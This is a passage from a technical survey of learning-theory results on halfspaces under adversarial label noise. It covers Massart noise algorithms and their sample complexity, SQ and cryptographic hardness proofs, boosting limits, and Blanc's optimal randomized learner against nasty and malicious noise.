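Step 3 weights each example by 1/(|w · x| + γ). Without this weight, it would be gradient descent on the Leaky-ReLU loss, which gives too much influence to inputs far from the hyperplane. Dividing by |w · x| alone would cancel that influence exactly. But only the clean halfspace is sure to have a margin, so inputs may lie arbitrarily close to the current hyperplane, and a single such example could move w far off course. Adding γ limits the weight to 1/γ. With γ = 0.1, an input at distance 0.9 has weight 1 and an input on the hyperplane has weight 10, so at η = 0.10 no step is longer than 18s.

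*The progress in each step.* Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure how far the average step moves w in the direction of w*. Leaving out the factor s, the contribution of an input x depends on whether the two halfspaces agree about it:

- If they agree, it is −2(η − η(x)) · (|w · x| − |w* · x|)/(|w · x| + γ). The fraction is at most 1, so the contribution is at least −2(η − η(x)).
- If they disagree, it is 2(1 − η − η(x)) · (|w · x| + |w* · x|)/(|w · x| + γ). Since |w* · x| is at least γ, the fraction is at least 1, and the contribution is at least 2(1 − η − η(x)).

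Since err(w, x) is η(x) in the first case and 1 − η(x) in the second, both lower bounds equal 2(err(w, x) − η). Average progress is therefore at least twice the amount by which the noisy error of w exceeds η. Without a margin, |w* · x| could be tiny, and a mistake near both hyperplanes might produce almost no progress.

In the first case, if the labels of x flip less often than the cap allows, x can push w away from w* even though w already classifies it correctly.

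The squared distance between w and w* starts at 1. While the noisy error is at least η + ε/2, each step reduces the squared distance by at least 2sε on average, but the length of the step adds back at most 4s²/γ². Let T = 16/(γ²ε²) be the number of steps and let s = γ/(2√T). If the noisy error stayed this high for the whole run, the reductions would total at least 4 and the increases at most 1, which would make the squared distance negative. A more careful version of this argument shows that, with probability at least 1/2, at least one w in the run has a noisy error below η + ε/2.

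For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a run takes 16 million examples. After eight runs, the chance that none has produced a good halfspace is at most 1 in 256. The last halfspace computed may not be a good one, so the test sample in step 5 is essential.

The algorithm uses the noise cap η in its update. A learner who does not know η can run it with values spaced ε apart between 0 and 1/2, reusing the same training examples each time, and pick the result that does best on test data. With ε = 0.01, this takes about 50 runs.

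### How many examples each method needs

Diakonikolas and Zarifis independently found an algorithm that needs about as many examples as the Perspectron. It weights each input by 1/max(|w · x|, γ/2), whereas the Perspectron uses 1/(|w · x| + γ). For γ = 0.1, an input at distance 0.5 has weight 2 instead of 1.7, and an input at distance 0.02 has weight 20 instead of 8.3. Diakonikolas and Zarifis derive the update from a sequence of convex losses. The noisy error becomes convex in w if the |w · x| in the weight is fixed at its value for the previous weight vector, so each step uses a new loss that approximates the noisy error near the current w.

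Both papers note that the same weighting works with a more traditional method, which estimates each direction accurately before using it to rule out part of the space of weight vectors. That method needs about 1/(γ⁴ε²) examples. Taking a small, noisy step after every example removes the remaining factor of 1/γ², because the errors in individual steps largely average out over the run.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. All the methods run in polynomial time and guarantee a noisy error of η + ε.

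| Method | Year | Noise | Classifier | Examples | At γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, simple version | 2019 | Random only | One halfspace | 1/(γ⁴ε²) | 100 million |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, main algorithm | 2019 | Massart | List of halfspaces | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 10 trillion |
| Chen and colleagues | 2020 | Massart | One halfspace | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10 billion |
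| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 2025 | Massart | One halfspace | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1 million |
| Diakonikolas and Zarifis | 2025 | Massart | One halfspace | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1 million |

The 2020 method does not always beat the 2019 one. When γ is smaller than ε², the list of halfspaces needs fewer examples.

The two 2025 algorithms match the rate that two groups reached in 2023 for random noise, so by this measure Massart noise is no harder than random noise. But both need far more examples than the roughly 12,500 that are enough at a cap of 0.10 with unlimited computing time.

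Part of this difference seems unavoidable. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite evidence that efficient algorithms need at least on the order of 1/(γε²) + 1/(γ²ε) examples, even for random noise. The 1/(γε²) term applies to statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. In the example, the two terms add up to about 110,000, so a better algorithm of this type could improve on the Perspectron's rate by a factor of about nine.

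### Caps that depend on distance

A single cap has to cover the most ambiguous inputs, even if annotators rarely make mistakes on the rest. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also study *Massart generalized linear models*, in which the cap falls as inputs get further from the clean hyperplane:

η(x) ≤ (1 − |σ(w* · x)|)/2.

Here σ is a nondecreasing function with σ(−t) = −σ(t). Choosing σ(t) = (1 − 2η) · sign(t) gives the ordinary Massart cap. With σ(t) = t, labels can flip with probability up to 0.4 at a distance of 0.2 from the hyperplane, but only up to 0.1 at a distance of 0.8.

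The guarantee is now the average cap plus ε. If half the inputs lie at each of these two distances, the average cap is 0.25, while an algorithm given only the largest cap would guarantee 0.4. If the adversary flips fewer labels than the caps allow, the floor may be far below the average cap.

The algorithm replaces β · sign(w · x) in the Perspectron's update with σ(w · x). Near the current hyperplane, σ(w · x) can be close to zero, so mistakes there change w less. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compensate with a larger weight, 1/(|w · x| + αγ), where α = ε/(2 − ε). Steps can then be about 2/ε times as long, which makes the run noisier and raises the number of examples needed to order 1/(γ²ε⁴). At γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10 billion instead of 1 million. They could not determine whether the extra factor of 1/ε² is necessary.

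Their algorithm needs to know σ. Chen and colleagues, who introduced this kind of model, handle an unknown σ and let the adversary exceed the cap by up to ζ at any input, which can take flip probabilities past 1/2. They guarantee a noisy error of at most the average cap plus ζ + ε, but need many more examples.

When caps vary, it is risky to settle regions one at a time, as the 2019 algorithm does. In the example with two distances, an error of 0.25 matches the average cap over all inputs but is far too high for a region where the cap is 0.1. If the algorithm fixed its predictions there, it could not offset the excess error elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps splitting and merging regions, and finalizes its predictions in a region only once their error is close to that region's average cap. The resulting classifier is generally not a halfspace, but when ζ = 0 and there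 is a suitable margin, Chen and colleagues can find a single halfspace with the same guarantee.

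## Hardness proofs for doing better than the noise cap

Four results published between 2020 and 2022 provide the evidence that no efficient learner can close the gap between η and OPT for every distribution of inputs. Three apply to a broad but restricted class of algorithms, and the fourth applies to every polynomial-time algorithm but depends on a cryptographic assumption.

### Learning from approximate averages

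A statistical query (SQ) algorithm uses averages over the distribution instead of individual examples. It chooses a function of the input and the noisy label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance τ. In spam filtering, for example, the average could be the share of messages that contain the word "prize" and are marked as spam. If τ = 0.01 and the algorithm receives 0.03, the true share lies between 0.02 and 0.04.

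Averaging over about 1/τ² real examples is enough to answer such a query. An SQ algorithm therefore counts as efficient if the number of queries and 1/τ both grow at most polynomially with the number of features. Most known learning methods fit this model, including gradient descent, which needs only average gradients, and the 2019 and 2020 algorithms that reach η + ε. The main exception is Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of equations exactly. It can learn parities (rules such as "spam if an odd number of these words appears") from clean examples, which no efficient SQ algorithm can do.

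A lower bound in this model needs no unproven assumption and applies however the algorithm chooses its queries. But it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that uses the examples in some other way. It also doesn't mean that the examples contain too little information, since a learner with unlimited computing time can still get within ε of OPT.

### Four lower bounds

Chen and colleagues proved the first bound in 2020, alongside their algorithm. They showed that getting within a small ε of OPT takes a superpolynomial number of queries, even for simple rules that require several features to be present at once. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, call this result "very fragile". Its hard cases have OPT close to 1/2, and it does not rule out an efficient algorithm with an error of, for example, 2·OPT. With OPT = 0.001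 and a cap of 0.10, such an algorithm would have an error of 0.002, almost as good as reaching the floor.

Diakonikolas and Kane proved that no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η, even when OPT is tiny. This rules out guarantees of 2·OPT, 100·OPT and √OPT. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, then raised this bound to η itself. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, extended the bound to all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that no one can quickly solve learning with errors (LWE), a problem on which many encryption schemes rely.

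In the table, M is the number of features, and a can be any constant between 0 and 1.

| Result | Algorithms covered | Error out of reach | OPT in the hard cases | Cap η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Efficient SQ | OPT + ε for small ε | Close to 1/2 and within a factor of 2 of η | Close to 1/2 |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | Efficient SQ | A constant fraction of η | As small as 2^(−(log M)^a) | Any value below 1/2 |
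| Nasser and Tiegel | Efficient SQ | Noticeably below η | As small as 2^(−(log M)^a) | Any value up to 1/2 |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | All polynomial-time, if LWE is hard | A constant fraction of η | As small as 2^(−(log M)^a) | A small constant |

All four results allow the learner to output any classifier it can evaluate quickly, not just a halfspace. Diakonikolas and Kane also give a sharper bound for η close to 1/2, which approaches η as η approaches 1/2.

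The quantity 2^(−(log M)^a) shrinks faster than any power of 1/log M but more slowly than any power of 1/M. The bounds could not go much lower, because the problem becomes easy once OPT is well below ε/M. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a learner needs about 100,000 examples, ignoring constants. If OPT is one in a million, usually none of those labels is flipped, and any halfspace that fits all the examples is accurate enough.

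These results concern very large M. Nasser and Tiegel's theorem requires log M/(log log M)³ to be at least a large constant times log(1/OPT). Even if that constant were 1, OPT = 0.01 would require an M with nearly 900 digits. The theorem shows that no efficient SQ algorithm works for every M, but it does not prove that a spam filter with a million features cannot achieve error below η.

Nasser and Tiegel's bound holds even if every flip probability is either 0 or η. At η = 1/2, uniformly random labels on a tiny share of inputs are enough to make it hard to beat random guessing, even though all other labels are correct. The same holds for Tsybakov noise, which requires flip probabilities near 1/2 to be rare. Suppose that a share t of inputs have flip probability 1/2 − t and the rest have flip probability 0. Tsybakov's condition allows this (with A = 1 and α = 1/2), and OPT is below t/2. But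 for large enough M, an efficient SQ algorithm cannot achieve error noticeably below 1/2 − t.

### How a few noisy inputs hide the rule

The lower bounds of Diakonikolas and Kane and of Nasser and Tiegel both use constructed data whose labels a halfspace predicts almost perfectly but whose averages look like those of data with meaningless labels.

Nasser and Tiegel's version is simpler. With η = 0.10, the noisy label is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The input has m coordinates and is standard Gaussian in every direction except one, which is secret. Along the secret direction, inputs fall only on narrow, evenly spaced stripes. Near the centre, the stripes for label −1 sit slightly to one side of those for label +1, but far from the centre the two sets coincide.

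| Position along the secret direction | Share of inputs | Noisy labels there |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, on the +1 stripes | About 90% | Always +1 |
| Centre, on the −1 stripes | About 10% | Always −1 |
| Tails | Tiny, say 0.1% | +1 with probability 0.9 |

The true rule predicts −1 on the central −1 stripes and +1 everywhere else. Labels therefore flip with probability 0.10 in the tails and never in the centre. The noise stays within the cap, and the Bayes error floor is 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001.

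This rule switches back and forth a finite number of times along the secret direction, so in the original coordinates it is the sign of a polynomial, not a halfspace. A polynomial becomes a linear function if every product of coordinates counts as a separate feature. For instance, the equation of a circle in x₁ and x₂ defines a hyperplane in the features x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The M features of the hard halfspace are products of this kind.

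An SQ algorithm has trouble finding the stripes because narrow, evenly spaced slices of a Gaussian have nearly the same moments (the averages of t, t², t³ and so on) as the whole Gaussian. Shifting the slices a little hardly changes these moments. Any low-degree polynomial therefore has about the same average over the +1 examples, the −1 examples and ordinary Gaussian inputs. More complicated functions can detect the stripes, but only if they vary along roughly the right direction. The number of nearly perpendicular candidate directions is exponential in m, and each query can test only a small share of them.

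An efficient SQ algorithm therefore cannot distinguish these data from Gaussian inputs whose labels are −1 with probability 0.10, independently of the input. On the second kind of data, every classifier has an error of at least 0.10. If an efficient SQ algorithm could find a classifier with noticeably lower error on the first kind, it could tell the two apart with one more query to measure that error. So on the first kind, no efficient SQ algorithm can do noticeably better than the trivial classifier that always predicts +1, which has an error of 0.10.

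The flips in the tails are essential to the proof, even though they affect only one label in 10,000. Consider the polynomial whose sign is the true rule. Without flips, it would be negative on every −1 example and positive on every +1 example, so its averages over the two groups would differ and a query could reveal the rule. The flipped examples are labeled −1 where the polynomial is positive and enormous, so even a few of them raise the average over the −1 examples to match the average over the +1 examples. A learner who knew which inputs lay in the tails could discard them and learn the rule from the remaining clean examples.

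Diakonikolas and Kane use stripes that widen with distance from the centre until the two sets overlap. They could only show that the density of +1 inputs in the tails is at least some fraction c of the density of −1 inputs. To keep the flip probability there at or below η, they must make the label −1 rarer overall, which weakens the bound. With c = 1/2 and η = 0.10, the label −1 can have a probability of at most 0.053, which is also the error of always predicting +1. Nasser and Tiegel avoid this loss because their densities are equal in the tails.

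### From hidden stripes to cryptography

An SQ bound does not cover every algorithm, so Diakonikolas, Kane, Manurangsi and Ren turned to the learning with errors (LWE) problem to show that the stripes are hard to find. Each LWE sample consists of a random vector x of n integers modulo q and a number y. The task is to tell whether every y equals x · s plus a little noise, modulo q, for a fixed secret vector s, or every y is completely random. They assume that this takes more than 2^(n^β) time for every constant β below 1. The fastest known algorithm for a closely related lattice problem takes time exponential in n.

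Arithmetic modulo q produces the stripes. If one keeps only the samples whose y is close to a chosen value, x · s must be close to that value plus a multiple of q, so the kept inputs lie on evenly spaced stripes along the direction of s. With suitable rescaling, the samples kept for one set of values become the +1 examples, and those kept for another set the −1 examples. If y was random, there are no stripes and the labels carry almost no information. An efficient learner with an error well below η would therefore distinguish LWE samples from samples with random y, and so solve LWE.

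The noise in LWE blurs the edges of the stripes. Where a blurred +1 stripe meets a −1 stripe, the two labels can become equally likely, which violates a noise cap below 1/2. Diakonikolas and colleagues cut gaps into the −1 stripes to leave room for the blurred +1 stripes.

The result doesn't determine the constant in front of η or rule out algorithms that are only slightly slower than polynomial, with running times such as M^(log M). The number of product features grows so quickly that even the strongest plausible assumption about LWE gives no better bound with this method.

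### Boosting with an unhelpful weak learner

Boosting builds an accurate classifier from a *weak learner*, a procedure that finds classifiers only slightly better than guessing. It runs the weak learner repeatedly on reweighted data, usually with more weight on the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong, and combines the results. In *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) designed a booster that works for any class of rules. The weak learner's error must be at most 1/2 − γ whenever the flip probabilities stay below 1/2 − α (here γ is the advantage over guessing, not a margin). The final classifier has a noisy error of at most η(1 + O(α)).

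They also proved that a booster that treats the weak learner as a black box can do almost no better than this, assuming one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and they can be used to build a pseudorandom function, a fixed rule whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random labels.

Suppose η = 0.10 and α = 0.1. A pseudorandom function assigns the clean label +1 to 10.2% of inputs and −1 to the rest. The label flips with probability 0.10 on a random subset of the inputs with clean label −1, and this subset makes up a share ρ of all inputs. The Bayes error floor is therefore ρη, which is 5 in a million when ρ = 0.00005.

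The weak learner in the proof is as unhelpful as its guarantee permits. It predicts −1 almost everywhere. The only exceptions are inputs that the booster has made so frequent that it could work out their usual labels by itself. The booster can respond in several ways:

- If it leaves the data as they are, always predicting −1 is wrong only about 10% of the time. The weak learner has met its guarantee and revealed nothing.
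- If it keeps every +1 example but only one in six of the −1 examples, always predicting −1 is wrong about 41% of the time. This still beats the required 49.5%.
- If it keeps only one in nine of the −1 examples, +1 becomes the more common label and always predicting −1 fails. But a noisy input, whose label was +1 with probability 0.10, now has the label +1 with probability 0.50. This exceeds the limit of 0.40, so the guarantee no longer applies.

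At one in six, the noisy inputs have a flip probability of exactly 0.40. So a booster that reweights enough to get useful information from the weak learner has already violated the condition under which the learner is guaranteed to provide it.

The booster cannot remove the noisy inputs because it cannot identify them. An input labelled +1 might be a true +1 or a flipped −1, and the pseudorandom function does not help tell them apart. The booster also cannot check whether an input's label varies, because there are so many possible inputs that it almost never receives the same one twice.

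The booster could thus have simulated everything it learns from the weak learner. If its final classifier had an error noticeably below 10.2%, it would predict a pseudorandom function on unseen inputs better than the constant −1 does, which is impossible. Kalai and Servedio proved in 2003 that boosters cannot get below η under random classification noise, but in that setting η is also the floor, whereas here the floor is 20,000 times lower than the cap. The bound does not apply to algorithms that use the structure of a particular class, such as halfspaces.

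### When the rule changes over time

The gap between cap and floor also appears when the clean rule changes during training, as when spammers alter their messages. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) let the distribution move by a total variation distance of at most Δ from one example to the next and assume that every clean halfspace has margin γ. Their efficient algorithm has an error of η + Δ^(1/3)/γ on the noisy labels, up to logarithmic factors. If every label in a round is flipped with the same probability, the first term becomes that round's floor, but under Massart noise it remains the cap.

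The algorithm's drift term is also larger than that of a learner with unlimited computing time. Using more past examples reduces random error, but older examples come from a distribution further from the current one. With Δ = 10⁻⁶, the algorithm uses about 10,000 recent examples, during which the distribution moves by at most 0.01. Its random error falls as 1/√n with the number of examples n. With unlimited computing time, a learner's random error falls as 1/n, so it can use a shorter window, and its drift term is √Δ/γ. For γ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the drift term is 0.1 for the algorithm and 0.01 for the learner with unlimited computing time.

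Ma and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the power of 1/3, even when every label flips with probability 1/3. Their bound applies to algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, and extending it to all polynomial-time algorithms requires a further conjecture.

### Gaussian inputs bring the floor within reach

The hard examples depend on a very unusual input distribution, whose features are all products of a few hidden coordinates. The construction fails if the inputs themselves are Gaussian and the rule is a halfspace. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that low-degree polynomials closely approximate a halfspace from above and below under a Gaussian distribution. If the +1 and −1 examples both matched the Gaussian's low-order moments, about the same share of each would lie on the positive side of the hyperplane. Massart noise makes that impossible because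 it keeps the labels correlated with the rule.

In 2015, Awasthi and colleagues found the first efficient algorithm to reach OPT + ε under Massart noise, for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and caps below about one in a million. Later algorithms work for every cap below 1/2 and for a wider family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. They run in time polynomial in the number of features d, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η). But they require the hyperplane to pass through the centre of the distribution, so that both clean labels are equally common.

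For other halfspaces, the cost depends on the probability p of the rarer clean label. Adding a bias term does not help, because with its constant feature the inputs are no longer Gaussian. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution*, found an algorithm for any constant cap below 1/2. It reaches OPT + ε at a cost of

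d^(O(log(1/p))) · poly(1/ε),

with ε in place of p if ε is larger. They also proved a matching SQ lower bound. Going from p = 0.1 to p = 0.01 doubles log(1/p), and so roughly squares the part of the cost that depends on d. Once p is below ε, the problem becomes trivial, because always predicting the commoner label is good enough.

If the cap is exactly 1/2, the complexity is about d^(log(1/ε)) times a factor that depends only on ε, even when the classes are balanced. This case is realistic because human annotators sometimes guess on hard examples. Earlier algorithms failed here because they tried to recover the hyperplane itself, which takes at least 1/(1 − 2η) examples. Finding a classifier with nearly the same noisy error doesn't require that many.

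### Checking the assumption about the inputs

We usually can't be sure that the inputs are Gaussian, and these algorithms have no guarantee if they are not. *Testable learning* addresses this by letting the algorithm reject the data. If it accepts, its classifier must have an error of at most OPT + ε with high probability, whatever the true distribution. It must also usually accept data that satisfy the assumptions, so that it can't just reject everything.

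Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, give the first such algorithm for Gaussian inputs, Massart noise and hyperplanes in any position. It uses the 2021 algorithm to find a candidate halfspace h and then divides the space into thin slices parallel to h's hyperplane. In each slice, it checks that the share of inputs and their low-order moments match a Gaussian. It also checks, for every low-degree polynomial g, that the average of

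h(x) · y · g(x)²

is at least about 1 − 2η times the average of g(x)². With a cap of 0.10, the correct halfspace has an average of h(x) · y of at least 0.8 at every input, so it passes. If some other halfspace were much better than h, then h would often be wrong where the two disagree. A polynomial that is large there and small elsewhere would expose the error.

Certification greatly increases the complexity of learning at high noise. The number of features is raised to an exponent of order 1/(1 − 2η)², up to logarithms, multiplied by a power of log(1/p) or log(1/ε), whichever is smaller. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is about 1.6 at η = 0.10 and 25 at η = 0.40. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that SQ algorithms that test the assumptions cannot avoid this dependence on η, even if the hyperplane passes almost through the centre. Without testing, the complexity in that setting is only polynomial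 in 1/(1 − 2η).

### Rare classes and the shape of the noise

Even when flips are random, efficient algorithms can need far more examples than are information-theoretically necessary if one class is rare. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the rarer class has probability about ε, where ε is the target error. About d/ε examples contain enough information to get within ε of the floor, but the best known efficient algorithm needs about d/ε², and an SQ lower bound suggests that this is unavoidable. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two sample sizes are 100,000 and 10 million.

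*Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) traces the extra difficulty to the first step, finding roughly which way the hyperplane faces. Its method averages all inputs that carry the rarer label. If the rarer class makes up 1% of inputs and the labels are clean, these inputs all come from one thin tail of the Gaussian, and their average lies 2.67 standard deviations from the centre in the direction the hyperplane faces. If 10% of all labels flip at random, the inputs with the rarer label include 0.9% of the data from the true tail and 9.9% from the other class. Their average is then only 0.20 standard deviations from the centre, so random variation in other directions can easily hide it.

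Flips that concentrate near the hyperplane do much less harm. The mislabelled inputs then lie on the same side of the centre as the true tail, so they pull the average in the right direction. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that about d/p examples are enough to find the direction if the flip probability falls steadily with distance from the hyperplane. This holds even if the probability falls very slowly and labels at the hyperplane are almost random. Setting the threshold takes about 1/ε² more examples, regardless of d.

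A learner with access to both kinds of labels can first find the direction using about d/p examples from careful annotators, who make mistakes mainly on ambiguous cases. It then needs only about d/ε + 1/ε² examples with uniformly flipped labels to get within ε of the error floor for those labels. The SQ lower bound does not apply because it assumes the learner sees only uniformly flipped labels.

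## Recovering the true labels when the adversary sees the data

When chance decides which labels an adversary can reach, a learner with enough data can recover the clean rule. Diochnos shows that choosing the classifier with the fewest training mistakes is then no harder than under random flips. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which fraction η of the examples to replace, so the learner's clean error on new inputs has a lower limit above zero. More data does not lower this limit, because a sample twice as large lets the adversary corrupt twice as many examples.

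### One ambiguous newsletter

Suppose η = 0.10 and a fifth of all mail consists of identical copies of one newsletter. Two clean rules are possible, and they differ only in whether the newsletter is spam. Whichever rule is true, the adversary flips the labels of half the copies. This uses the whole budget, a tenth of the sample, and leaves equal numbers of copies labeled spam and legitimate. Both rules then fit the data equally well, however many examples there are.

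A filter that always gives the newsletter the same label is wrong about every copy under one of the two rules, so its clean error may be 2η = 0.20. A filter that tosses a coin for each copy is wrong about half of them under either rule, which gives a clean error of η = 0.10. No other strategy guarantees a lower clean error. If a filter blocks the newsletter with probability p, its clean errors under the two rules are 0.2(1 − p) and 0.2p, which add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.10 or more.

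All these filters have a noisy error of 0.10, which is the floor, so tests on noisy labels cannot tell them apart.

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz gave this argument when they introduced nasty noise in 2002. Their adversary changes only labels and does not need to see the sample. Blanc writes in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) that this is typical of label flipping. He and Gregory Valiant showed in 2025 that an adversary who sees the sample before flipping labels is no harder to handle than one who commits in advance, up to polynomial factors in data and computing time.

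### Why the fewest training mistakes can mean an error of 2η

The obvious method is to pick the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the corrupted sample. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this only guarantees a clean error of at most 2η + ε. Suppose the adversary replaces 1,000 of 10,000 examples, so η is 10%. The true rule makes at most 1,000 mistakes on the corrupted sample, so the chosen classifier does too. But all of its mistakes may fall on examples that the adversary left alone. It may also be wrong about the 1,000 original examples that the adversary removed, which the learner never sees. It would then make 2,000 mistakes on the 10,000 clean examples, or 20%. The ε covers the difference between the sample and new inputs, and it shrinks with more data.

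The newsletter shows that no fixed prediction can guarantee an error below 2η. For randomized predictions, Bshouty and colleagues proved only a lower bound of η. Whether a learner could reach that bound remained open for more than two decades.

### Charging each candidate for the corruption it implies

Blanc closed the gap with a learner that gives each input a probability of being spam and draws its prediction accordingly. The learner is not given the true rule, and it cannot have a low error under every candidate, because some candidates contradict each other. For each candidate, it computes how much corruption the adversary would have needed if that candidate were true. It then looks for one randomized classifier whose error under each candidate is at most that amount plus ε. For the true rule, the amount is at most about η, so the clean error is at most η + ε. The learner does not need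 η as an input.

If the adversary can only flip labels, a candidate's charge is the share of training labels that disagree with it. Suppose 70% of the newsletter's labels are "spam" and all other training labels agree with both candidates. The "spam" candidate has a charge of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the "legitimate" candidate has a charge of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A filter that blocks the newsletter with probability p must satisfy 0.2(1 − p) ≤ 0.06 and 0.2p ≤ 0.14. The only solution is p = 0.7, the share of the newsletter's labels that are "spam".

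This filter has a noisy error of 0.084, while always blocking the newsletter would reach the floor of 0.06. Randomizing therefore limits clean error but raises noisy error.

A suitable classifier always exists. Suppose first that the learner knew how likely each candidate was. It could then weight the candidates by likelihood and predict the majority label. If candidates with a total weight of 80% label a message as spam, this prediction is wrong with probability 20%. The candidates' average disagreement with the message's observed label is at least as high: 20% if the message is marked as spam, and 80% if it is marked as legitimate. The majority prediction's average error is therefore at most the average disagreement, whatever the weights. Since the learner can meet this bound for every weighting, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some random mixture of classifiers meets it for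 all candidates at once.

The majorities are essential because mixing the candidates themselves is not enough. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of mail, exactly one kind is spam, and the adversary uses a budget of 0.10 to mark everything as legitimate. Each of the ten candidate filters blocks one kind of mail, and its clean error is 0.20 if it blocks the wrong kind. A filter that blocks nothing has a clean error of 0.10, but it is not a candidate. Blanc proves that any learner restricted to mixing candidates has an expected clean error of at least 2η(1 − η) in the worst case, which is 0.18 at this budget. A majority vote of three different candidates blocks nothing, since no kind of mail gets two votes.

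For flipped labels, Blanc's learner needs about d/ε⁴ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the class. If a clean error of 1.01η + ε is good enough, about d/ε examples suffice.

### When the adversary also replaces inputs

Counting only label disagreements can underestimate the corruption when the adversary replaces whole messages. Suppose the newsletter and bank alerts each make up 10% of mail, and the other 80% is spread evenly over about 1,000 rare kinds. The adversary replaces nearly all the bank alerts with wrongly labeled copies of the newsletter. It leaves only as many bank alerts as there are messages of each rare kind, and gives those the wrong label too.

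In the corrupted sample, the newsletter makes up 20% of mail with evenly split labels, and every other kind looks rare and consistently labelled. The learner can only guess the newsletter's label, which adds 5% to its clean error. It also gets all the bank alerts wrong because it cannot tell which rare-looking kind has the wrong label, and this adds another 10%. Distrusting all the rare-looking kinds would add far more error. The total is 15%, or 3η/2. Blanc proves that this is the best possible limit for a learner that does not know how common each input really is.

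A learner with a trustworthy sample of unlabelled mail can do better. The newsletter makes up 10% of real mail but 20% of the training sample, so the adversary must have replaced at least a tenth of the training examples, whichever candidate is true. Every candidate's charge is therefore about 0.10. The unlabelled sample also shows that bank alerts are common, and the learner can guess at random on both bank alerts and the newsletter, for a clean error of 5% + 5% = 10%.

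Blanc's general charge combines both kinds of evidence. For a candidate c and a group of inputs G, it is

(share of the sample where c disagrees with the label or the input is in G) − (share of real inputs in G).

On a clean sample labelled by c, the two shares are equal apart from sampling error. Replacing one of n examples changes the first share by at most 1/n, so the difference is a lower bound on the share of replaced examples. The final charge is the largest difference over a family of groups, where a group may include an input with some probability. The family must be rich enough for a suitable classifier to exist, but simple enough that sampling error doesn't inflate the charges. With about d/ε² labelled and d/ε⁴ unlabelled examples, the learner reaches an error of η + ε.

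The table gives the lowest clean error that a learner can guarantee in the worst case, leaving out ε.

| Adversary | Fixed predictions | Randomized predictions | Both at η = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips labels only | 2η | η | 0.20 and 0.10 |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) | 0.111 and 0.056 |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 0.20 and 0.15 |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 2η | η | 0.20 and 0.10 |

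For malicious noise, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that randomizing could reduce the error by a factor of 6/7 with a reasonable amount of data. Blanc improved the factor to 1/2, which is optimal, and the same learner achieves an error of 3η/2 under nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues had already found a general conversion for learners that must work for every input distribution. It turns a clean error of τ under malicious noise into about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise, and Blanc's results show that this increase in error is unavoidable.

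No single learner achieves the best error under both malicious noise and label flipping, so the learner must be chosen for the kind of tampering expected. If 70% of the marks on the newsletter are spam, the learner must block it with probability 0.7 to achieve the best error under label flipping. If the adversary had instead added the legitimate marks as extra examples, the learner would have to block it with probability at least 0.79 to meet the malicious-noise limit.

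### An efficient algorithm, given an oracle

Blanc's learner for a known input distribution searches through mixtures by brute force. He asked whether an efficient algorithm could do the same with an oracle that finds the candidate with the fewest mistakes on any labelled dataset. Klivans and colleagues found one a few months later. It keeps a weighted mix of candidates and updates it over T rounds:

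1. Take the majority vote of the current mix.
2. For each candidate, compute the vote's excess, the amount by which its error under that candidate is above the candidate's charge. The current mix determines which group G the charge uses.
3. Use the oracle to find a candidate with a large total excess so far, with a penalty that keeps the mix from changing too abruptly.
4. Shift the mix towards that candidate, and start the next round.

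The final classifier picks one of the rounds at random for each prediction and uses that round's vote.

In step 3, each candidate's total depends linearly on the labels it assigns, so finding the best candidate is the same as minimizing a weighted count of mistakes, which the oracle can do.

Blanc's majority argument ensures that the average excess over the current mix is at most about ε in every round. A theorem from online optimization, the study of decisions made one round at a time, then limits how far any fixed candidate's total excess over T rounds can rise above the total for the mixes. This difference grows at most as T^(3/4), so its average per round shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4). The limit applies to the true rule even though the algorithm never identifies it.

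The number of oracle calls is therefore of order 1/ε⁴. The algorithm as written sets T = (300/ε)⁴, which is about 8 × 10¹⁷ rounds at ε = 0.01. The number of rounds is polynomial in 1/ε, but the algorithm is impractical unless far fewer are enough.

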